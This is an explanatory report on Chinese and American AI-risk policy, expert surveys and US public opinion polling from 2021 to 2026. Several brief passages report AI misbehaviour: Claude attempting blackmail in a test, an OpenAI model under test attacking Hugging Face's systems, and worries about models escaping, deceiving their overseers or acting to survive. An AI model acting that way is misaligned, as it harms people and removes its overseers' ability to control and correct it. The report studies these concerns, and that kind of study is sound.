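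The clearest early statement was the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which the science ministry's expert committee, led by Xue Lan, published in September 2021. One of its six basic norms was to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan calls this the first hint that specific concerns about frontier AI were entering policy discussion. But he points out that the norms were nonbinding guidance from a single ministry and did not necessarily represent the leadership's views.

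The committee could have meant that people must be able to stop a machine that no longer obeys them, or that the Chinese state must keep hold of the technology. Some evidence suggests the second meaning. Party leaders who called for "controllable" AI seem to have been thinking mostly of national security and sovereign control. Even the 2021 AGI paper came out of an Academy of Engineering project whose title included 自主可控, roughly "independent and controllable", a phrase officials use for technology that China can make and run without depending on foreigners. A system could meet that standard even if no one in China could control its behavior.

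However, the norm refers to human control and does not mention the state or the country. It also provides that people should be free to refuse AI services, withdraw from an interaction with an AI system and halt a system's operation at any time. Someone concerned mainly with the Party's control of technology would have little reason to begin with a user's right to refuse or withdraw.

The committee was probably thinking of human oversight in general rather than superintelligence, though its words were broad enough to include loss of control. The right to refuse a service is useful to someone who dislikes a recommendation algorithm, and the right to halt a system applies to a faulty factory robot. Human oversight was also a standard theme in AI ethics by then. Zeng had counted at least 76 sets of AI principles worldwide by the end of October 2020, and the European Union's 2019 guidelines listed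 human agency and oversight first among their requirements. Zeng, at least, knew the argument about superintelligence well and may have had it in mind, but members could approve the sentence without accepting that argument.

Singer and colleagues are more confident, writing that Chinese policymakers "clearly saw" risks from powerful future systems but gave priority to controlling content. The priority on content control is well supported, but the claim that policymakers clearly saw these risks rests mainly on one clause in a non-binding document and is too strong for them as a group.

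The binding rules of the period dealt with what people saw online. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on deepfakes in 2022. The deepfake rules required providers to label synthetic content conspicuously. Both sets of rules were meant to protect what Chinese officials call content security, which means keeping material that threatens the Party's control of information off the internet. They were not meant to cover an AI system that deceived its developers in a laboratory, however capable, as long as it did not produce or spread content for the public.

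The rules did give the government useful tools, including the *anquan* reviews and a registry of algorithms. Concordia's *New report on the state of AI safety in China* notes that officials could adapt both to frontier AI, although they had not done so by October 2023. The United States had no comparable national system in 2022, so China had more of the tools for regulating dangerous AI systems, even though it had built them for another purpose.

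Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, was also worried about deepfakes. He helped establish Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978, served as an expert on robots for the state's main high-technology programme and belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. At the government's annual internet conference in Wuzhen in 2022, Zhang said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached or surpassed human intelligence, but that "we have already lost control while machines’ intelligence remains so rudimentary".

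Zhang was describing a different problem, the difficulty of controlling neural networks, which he has long criticised as fragile and hard to explain, though people could still switch them off. Out of context, his remark sounds more alarming than anything in the 2021 paper. He considered these faults an immediate worry rather than a long-term one. In the same speech, he named deepfake fraud as a significant present danger but dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons. Liu and colleagues cite a 2018 article by Zhang for the view that true AI was still very far off.

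Zhang distinguished deliberate misuse from accidents. He wanted the law and public opinion to restrain misuse. To prevent accidents, he recommended rigorous evaluations, supervision of AI systems from research through to use, and remedies prepared in advance. Someone worried about superintelligence could have proposed the same measures. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells safeguards for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to recommend them. However, he had been pointing out the weaknesses of deep learning for years.

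## American researchers and policymakers in 2023 and 2024

ChatGPT influenced the debate indirectly. It came with no warning about extinction or misuse, but it handled language far better than many researchers had expected, and legislators who had never used a language model could now try one. OpenAI released a much more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023, and within three months the heads of the leading laboratories had said publicly that their own work posed a risk of extinction. Officials in Washington took up the warning, but mostly in a narrower form.

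### From GPT-4 to the extinction statement

The first large public reaction was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

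The letter asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and automate all the jobs, and whether they should develop minds that might "outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and risk "loss of control of our civilization". It did not mention extinction. Someone worried only about propaganda could sign it, so the signatures don't show how many signers feared superintelligence. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

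Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, did not sign. He worked at Google and did not want to criticise the company while he was there. At the beginning of May he announced that he had left, tweeting that he did so to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google" (Reuters, *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology's 'dangers'*, 2023). He said he had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did (TechPowerUp, 2023). His immediate worries were about misuse, such as convincing false images and text, but he also thought that AI systems might eventually threaten humanity.

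On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as professors at Chinese universities. No leader of Meta had signed, and Yann LeCun, who led its AI research, was the only one of the three deep-learning Turing laureates who had not.

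The one-sentence statement called for no specific action, which probably explains why company heads could sign it two months after a letter that asked them to stop work. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote in a short preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped a succinct statement would make it easier.

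### Testimony in the Senate

Two weeks before he signed, Altman had testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat in the chair, read out Altman's 2015 remark about superhuman machine intelligence and the continued existence of humanity. He suggested that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Altman answered the question about jobs, and another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had still not told the senators his worst fear. Altman then spoke of "significant harm to the world", but not of extinction. Even if most of his audience was not thinking about loss of control, Altman was, since he wanted a new federal agency to license the most capable models and test whether a model could copy itself and escape.

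Amodei and Bengio were more direct before the same subcommittee in July 2023. Wasil and Durgin quote Amodei as saying that a sufficiently powerful AI without safeguards "could be a threat to humanity as a whole". He called this existential risk and placed it at the extreme end of a spectrum. He spent more of his testimony on misuse, particularly the possibility that AI would help many more people make biological weapons within two or three years.

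Bengio warned that people could lose control of a powerful system that had a badly specified goal and in effect aimed to survive. He thought this could happen in as little as a few years, and that people might have only a few chances to get it right. The usual approach to software, waiting for a failure and then repairing it, could therefore be extremely harmful.

Senators took up the weapons risk more readily. At a September hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023), Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, complained that Congress had paid too little attention to "so-called catastrophic risks", and gave the example of AI that helped terrorists develop unconventional weapons. Mitt Romney, the senior Republican present, said he was "more terrified about AI" than hopeful, and spoke of enormous risks to humanity. He also doubted that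 76-year-olds like him, who could barely use their smartphones, would work out how to regulate it.

### The executive order

One of the witnesses that day, Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, recommended that owners of very large computing clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced chips, report them to the government. Six weeks later, on 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order with a similar requirement. The order also required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time, and to share the results of their safety tests.

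The order did not mention extinction. It defined the models of concern partly by three examples of what they might do: help non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The first two are misuse, but the third is close to what Bengio had described in July. Its inclusion in a president's legal definition is good evidence that somebody in the White House understood the argument. The definition had limited effect because companies had to report what they were doing but did not have to stop. Most of the rest of the order dealt with privacy, discrimination, jobs and the government's own use of AI.

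### The Senate forum, the Romney framework and the roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine private "AI Insight Forums", at which more than 150 experts spoke to senators. The eighth, in December 2023, was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Anyone invited would have understood that extinction was on the agenda, although the title mentioned neither extinction nor misuse. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) object that the press and public could not attend any of the forums and that the Senate released no comprehensive record. Outsiders can read the witnesses' written statements but can't tell which arguments persuaded the senators.

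In April 2024 Romney and three colleagues from both parties proposed a framework for "extreme AI risks". They wanted a federal body to enforce safeguards on the very largest models against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. All of these threats involve misuse. Wasil and Durgin quote the senators' warning about foreign adversaries, terrorists and "less sophisticated bad actors". Romney himself used the word "existential" to reporters, so the framework's narrower wording may reflect what he thought other senators would accept. He didn't expect the framework to pass that year, because "we move as slow as molasses". The bill that followed in December was called the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, and Congress did not pass it.

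Schumer's own group, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page roadmap in May 2024. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* reports that the roadmap and its accompanying material mentioned existential risks only once. This is slightly unfair, since the four senators in the group also listed "potential doomsday scenarios" among their reasons for forming it, though their list of forums calls the one on this subject "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". They also asked committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it was and how large its risks would be, and then develop a policy. But they put this request in the chapter on national security and gave far more detail about funding, calling for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence.

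| Date | Event | Danger named |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Release of ChatGPT | None |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Loss of control, propaganda and lost jobs |
| May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google | Misuse, and a later threat to humanity |
| May 2023 | Altman's testimony | "Significant harm", with a test for models that escape |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Extinction |
| July 2023 | Amodei's and Bengio's testimony | Existential risk, loss of control and misuse |
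| October 2023 | Executive order | Misuse, and evasion of human control |
| December 2023 | Senate forum | "Doomsday scenarios" |
| April 2024 | Romney framework | Misuse |
| May 2024 | Senate roadmap | "Doomsday scenarios", bioweapons and undefined risks from AGI |

Extinction appeared mainly in nonbinding statements. When officials wrote or proposed rules, they focused on misuse, which existing agencies already knew how to think about and senators could accept as a risk without believing that a machine could have its own aims. Some of the safeguards would help with both risks, since testing for dangerous capabilities is useful whether a person or the model itself might use them. But keeping terrorists from using a model doesn't help if its own developers can't control it.

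A few members of Congress accepted the broader argument. Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a computer science degree, had signed the extinction statement. Don Beyer, another Democrat, reasoned that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity was too high to ignore. Blumenthal's view changed most visibly. In May 2023 he had assumed that Altman was talking about jobs. In September 2024 his subcommittee heard Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, say that many leading figures in AI thought the worst case was "literal human extinction". According to an essay in Time, Blumenthal replied that AI as smart as people was "very far from science fiction" and might be one to three years away.

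### Did researchers change their minds?

Hinton's case suggests that researchers may have issued the warnings of 2023 because they had become more worried or because they had become more willing to say so. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts surveys of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts ran the surveys in 2016, in the summer of 2022 and in the autumn of 2023. ChatGPT was released between the last two.

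All three surveys contained the same question. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

| Survey | Authors invited from | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of "extremely bad" | Year by which such machines have a 50% chance |
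|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | The same two | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | Six conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |

The median estimate did not change in seven years. The mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, though the wider range of venues could account for some of the drop. Researchers also moved their forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier in little more than a year, which can make the danger more urgent even if its probability stays the same.

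AI Impacts also asked whether society should give more priority to research on AI safety. The share of respondents who said yes rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, and was 70% in 2023. Most of this change happened before ChatGPT was released, when few researchers were talking to newspapers about AI safety.

These figures are uncertain. Different people answered each time, most of those invited did not respond, and 5% may be how respondents in a hurry express "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". In 2022, AI Impacts first asked a separate question about extinction or a permanent loss of power, and the median answer was also 5%. Other respondents were asked how likely this was to happen because of "human inability to control" advanced AI, and their median was 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome and so can't be more likely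 than the outcome itself. The same inconsistency appeared in 2023 with larger groups. As in YouGov's polls of the public, describing a particular danger seems to make it more believable.

After ChatGPT, researchers' willingness to speak about extinction seems to have changed more than their private estimates of the risk. If ChatGPT had made the typical researcher much more afraid, the 2023 survey should have shown it. In 2016, half of respondents already gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, but hardly any of them campaigned about it. Once Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three laboratories had signed a public statement about the risk, less famous researchers could express the same view without looking eccentric. Hinton both revised his estimate and became free to speak, and he influenced Washington far more than a change in the survey median could have.

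### Why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people around 2024, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who replied, about two-thirds were academics. Field found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that "we can always just turn off our AIs". Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

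Many respondents did not know the concepts on which the argument for superintelligence risk depends:

| Concept | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise systems more capable than people | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | Why very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation | 21% |
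| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% |

The abstract says only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, which overstates respondents' ignorance. In the detailed results, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, so 37% knew at least a little about it.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, and his data give this some support. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field also had respondents read a short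 passage, which for some was an argument for taking the risk seriously, and their views hardly changed. Five minutes' reading is a weak test, but one might expect a larger effect if ignorance were the main obstacle.

The two camps also overlap more than the public quarrel suggests. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks are generally overstated. These views are compatible, and at least a fifth of respondents must have held both.

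### The sceptics' case

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, made one version of the sceptical case in her December 2023 *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*. She argued that phrases like "God-like AI" use religious language to polarise a technical question. She compared the fear of AI with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Respectable physicists had discussed that possibility, but the collider ran without harm, and she argued that halting the research would have been a mistake.

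The comparison is weaker than it looks. Physicists had a strong independent reason to think the collider safe, because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth with greater energies for billions of years. Nobody has comparable evidence about machines more capable than people. Omaar proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence rather than telling senators to ignore the risk, because some experts warned of AGI, others dismissed it, and politicians could not know who was right. The institute would agree on a definition of AGI, design tests for it and plan what to do if somebody built it. The Senate roadmap also asked committees for a definition.

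IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, told one of Schumer's meetings that she did not think AI was an existential risk and that the country did not need a licensing system. IBM preferred to make developers and users legally liable for harm, and argued that many programmers examining an open model would find its dangers sooner than one company would. IBM had a commercial interest in opposing licensing, which would hurt its business, but the large companies that asked for licences may also have been acting in their own interest, since smaller competitors might struggle to obtain them. Open inspection helps less when even experts can't interpret a model's workings, and nobody can recall a published model once people have copied it.

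Other critics thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. The pause letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Within days Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on that paper rejected the letter. They argued that it dwelt on imaginary future minds while companies were exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. One of Field's respondents said the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

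Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied in the press release that society should address present harms as well as prepare for later ones, and that few people had worried about pandemics before Covid. He is right in principle, but politicians with limited time might not do both. In Washington, at least, concern about extinction did not displace all other issues. The Senate roadmap has chapters on workers, elections, privacy and copyright, and a single paragraph on the risks of AGI. The bills about catastrophic risk failed in those years, but so did bills on deceptive election material, privacy and high-risk AI systems. Hickok and Rotenberg, who list these other bills, blame secrecy and party politics for their failure, not fear of superintelligence.

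Another objection was that AGI was too far away to matter. Of Field's respondents, 42% agreed, and only 27% thought that existing methods could produce AGI. This objection has held up less well than the others. By December 2026, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described frontier models as solving complex, multistep problems on their own and writing their own internal code.

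### California's SB 1047

California came much closer than Congress to making developers responsible for catastrophic risks. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, submit to outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. The attorney general could have sued them over "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Critical harms also included comparable harm caused by a model acting with little human oversight, so the bill covered some loss of control as well as misuse, though it did not name extinction.

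Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Altman and Hassabis had both signed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but their companies opposed one of the first serious attempts to legislate. They may have had sincere objections to this particular bill, but their signatures were a poor guide to what their companies would support.

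Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Supporters could answer that new and unexpected abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, and that an imperfect law was better than none. The bill failed even though the legislators, the companies and the governor had all heard the argument about the danger, and most of them said they took it seriously.

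Newsom signed a milder transparency law a year later. In September 2026 he approved two more laws, which provide for independent assessors of frontier models and a register of AI auditors. LaCasse (2026) notes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that neither contains SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

### Reversal and renewed attention, 2025 and 2026

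President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The government now treated caution about AI mainly as an obstacle to beating China.

Some members of Congress continued to ask about loss of control. At a House hearing on competition with China in mid-2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, warned of a "rogue AI army" and announced a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values. Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had attempted blackmail. When Anthropic's Jack Clark described the company's safety testing, Dunn told him, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has followed such hearings closely, was encouraged by these questions but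 wrote in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that most of the session was about winning the race.

Attention rose sharply in 2026. In July an OpenAI model under test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, though he considered current models fairly safe.

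Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, called Coxon's posts "highly concerning". He added that Elon Musk had told him a year earlier that the odds of AI destroying humanity were 10% to 20% (International Business Times, 2026, *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*). Since Cruz already knew that a leading AI developer thought this, Coxon's resignation mostly changed how pressing the matter seemed.

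Others were not persuaded. A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damaged the credibility of the people who made them. The lawmaker still favoured a special committee on AI, because it would save the staff of other committees from having to learn the subject. Trump said he was not worried about extinction but about losing to China.

The main effort in the Senate was a bill that Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. LaCasse cites sources who said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated it. The resignation can't have been the only motive, because *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction* (The Indian Express) reports that Thune had already said in July that the bill would deal with "catastrophic risks". The senators considered letting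 the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

The language of advocacy had changed more than the law. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen, which are better known for work on product safety and clean government than on superintelligence. They asked for binding standards, but that month Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord, which relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety.

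Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027, though Trump can veto any bill they pass. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, while other members want compulsory evaluations, incident reports or a "kill switch". As of early December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which of these proposals could become law. Lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state rules or whether to create a new Senate committee on the subject.

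## The American public in 2023 and 2024

Americans became noticeably more uneasy about AI in the first seven months of 2023, and then their general concern levelled off. By the end of 2024, fewer said they were concerned about AI ending humanity than in spring 2023, although more worried about AI in their daily lives.

Pollsters asked about AI far more often in 2023 than before. About three-quarters of the 45 surveys on AI Impacts' list date from that year. But most of the questions were asked only once, so the evidence for a trend comes from a handful of series that repeated the same questions.

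### Polls that repeated a question

Pew Research Center (2026) has the best sample, because it recruits its panel at random instead of accepting volunteers. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited. The figure was 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and 52% in early August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The 2021 question began with a sentence explaining what AI programs do, which Pew later dropped, but the December 2022 and August 2023 rounds used the same wording. The margin of error in the 2026 round, with 3,488 respondents, was 1.8 points, so the 14-point rise is too large to be due to chance.

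Pew's question is a poor measure of fear of extinction. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in 2023, 61% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 42% of those under 30. But when YouGov asked in April 2023 about AI ending the human race, 30% of the oldest group were concerned, compared with 60% of the youngest. Older people seem to have disliked AI in daily life without expecting it to cause human extinction.

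In a Monmouth University telephone poll of 805 adults in January 2023, 55% were worried that AI could one day threaten humanity's existence, up from 44% in 2015. Answers to Monmouth's other repeated questions barely changed. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good was 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023, and the share expecting it to hurt the economy went from 72% to 73%. People had therefore become more worried about the threat to humanity's existence in particular, and this happened before GPT-4 or the pause letter. But because the polls were eight years apart, they don't show when the change happened or whether ChatGPT contributed to it.

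Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, asked people how much they worry "in your daily life" about AI's negative effects on themselves or society. It surveyed 2,444 adults in April 2023 and 2,407 in June, and adjusted the results to match the population. *Pulse 2024* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) repeated the question with 4,890 people between July and September 2024. The share worrying at least a fair amount rose from 28% in April 2023 to 32% in June 2023 and 41% in 2024.

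Elsey and Moss summarise the change using the probability of superiority, the chance that a randomly chosen person from the later survey worries more than a randomly chosen person from the earlier one. Ties count as half, so 50% would mean no difference. Between April 2023 and the summer of 2024 it was 58%, which they call a modest but reliable increase. The rise had almost stopped by early 2025. In *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, Elsey and Moss (2025) report that 44% of about 5,600 people surveyed worried at least a fair amount, and that the probability of superiority compared with the previous round was only 51%.

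The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, has run its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. AI Impacts lists a 2023 round with 1,169 respondents. The institute added its main questions about extinction in a 2023 supplement, so they have no baseline from before ChatGPT. In that supplement, 52% of respondents were concerned about AI ending the human race, slightly more than in YouGov's polls with the same wording.

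Concern fell in YouGov's polls on that question, which are the closest to the subject. In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) found 43% in a poll of 1,989 people that November. Between 27 November and 3 December 2024, the figure was 36% among 1,110 adults, according to the business website MarketingProfs. A drop of ten points is too large to be chance alone. Part of it could come from the surrounding questions, which differed between polls, but YouGov had already tested this in 2023. Its first poll asked about extinction just after mentioning fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and its second left that out and got the same result.

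| Series | What people say | Before 2023 | 2023 | 2024 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI | 37%, 38% | 52% | 51% | 52% (June 2026) |
| Monmouth | Worried about a threat to humanity's existence | 44% (2015) | 55% | n/a | n/a |
| Rethink Priorities | Worry at least a fair amount in daily life | n/a | 28%, 32% | 41% | 44% (early 2025) |
| YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | n/a | 46%, 43% | 36% | 45% (April 2026) |
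| Existential Risk Observatory | Name AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of extinction | 7% | 12% | 15% | 34% (summer 2026) |

In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues wrote that the evidence was mixed on whether Americans were becoming more negative about AI. Some of the disagreement arises because the surveys asked different questions. Someone who has started to worry about their job will report more worry to Rethink Priorities, but has no reason to report more concern about extinction to YouGov.

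### A worked example: 300 people at a time

The Existential Risk Observatory's open question is the only repeated measure of unprompted awareness, and its samples are small. According to the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, about 300 people answer each time, so the 7% in December 2022 was about 21 people and the 15% in April 2024 was about 45. Some of the rise could therefore be due to chance.

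For a random sample of n people in which a share p gives some answer, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.07 and n = 300, this is 1.96 × 0.0147, or 2.9 percentage points. With p = 0.15 and the same n, it is 4.0 points. The margin on the difference between the two rounds is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, √(2.9² + 4.0²), or about 5.0 points.

| Round | Named AI | Margin of error | Change since previous round | Margin on the change |
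|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 | +5 | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 | +3 | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 | +9 | ±6.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 | +10 | ±7.2 |

The rise from 7% to 15% is eight points with a margin of error of five, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain it. The first step, from 7% to 12%, barely exceeds its margin, and because the Observatory rounds to whole percentages, one or two respondents could determine whether it does. The step from 12% to 15% is well within the margin, and awareness could even have fallen slightly that year.

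All this assumes a random sample, but the Observatory's respondents are volunteers from Prolific, who may well follow technology more closely than other Americans. If they always have, the percentages are too high but the trend is still right. If Prolific's membership has changed since 2022, for example because more people who work with AI have joined, the trend could be wrong too, and sampling-error formulas would not detect it. Rethink Priorities also recruits through Prolific. It excludes people who fail attention checks and adjusts for age, education, party and other characteristics, but warns that this can't remove every bias.

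It is also somewhat unclear what the open-ended question measures. When the Existential Risk Observatory published the 24% figure, a commenter pointed out that people may know the argument about AI but consider three other dangers more likely. The post's author agreed in principle but doubted that this mattered much, because few people have three other serious worries about extinction. YouGov's polling suggests that more people do than the author assumed.

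### Why so many are concerned and so few name AI

In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of extinction. The shares who were at least somewhat concerned about each add up to 418%, so the average American was concerned about just over four. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. People with four or five concerns who may list only three will often leave out the fifth, which partly explains why 46% were concerned about AI but only 12% named it.

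AI ranked low in nearly every poll that compared it with other dangers or issues. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, 42% chose nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction and only 4% chose AI, the fewest for any of the five named causes. AI Impacts records similar results from two other polls. When the polling company Public First asked about seven dangers over the next fifty years, AI came last for the risk of a breakdown in civilisation. In a Fox News poll, AI came 13th of 16 issues, even though 56% of voters were concerned about it. In YouGov's 2025 list, AI had 16%, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid.

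The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities notes that people could take YouGov's question to be about how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Almost anyone could say they were concerned if the question were about how bad extinction would be. To separate these meanings, Rethink Priorities asked about daily worry, and 72% said they worried only a little or not at all about any of AI's negative effects, let alone extinction. YouGov's question also has no time limit, so someone thinking of the year 3000 could truthfully say they were concerned.

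The answer options also matter. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, asked voters about a "threat to the existence of the human race", and 76% were at least somewhat concerned. Its poll offered three levels of concern but only one answer for people who were not concerned, while YouGov offered two answers on each side.

Numerical estimates are no more stable. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) asked in early June 2023 for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the mean 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would say zero. In March, Public First had asked about the next hundred years and offered six possible answers, and the median was 1%. The gap between the medians is too large to be explained by a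 change in public opinion over three months. People who have never thought about a probability take hints from the form of the question, and Elsey and Moss doubt that respondents fully grasp what their percentages imply.

People may also hide their fears to avoid looking foolish. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess how many Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said they thought so themselves. The gap could mean that some respondents hid their own fears, or just that they overestimated other people's, and Rethink Priorities could not tell which.

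### Support for a pause

The American public was more supportive of the March 2023 pause letter than the AI laboratories were. YouGov first polled on it in early April, telling respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and describing their fears. Of 20,810 adults, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 13% opposed it.

YouGov then ran an experiment, giving each of 1,000 people one of three wordings at random. Support for a pause was 57% when the question didn't mention the letter, 61% with the original wording, and 60% when that wording also included the critics' view that a pause would threaten valuable research. YouGov concluded that wording made little difference, but each group had only about 330 people, so the experiment could have missed a difference of seven points. Support with the original wording was also lower than it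 had been a few days earlier, perhaps because the letter was no longer news.

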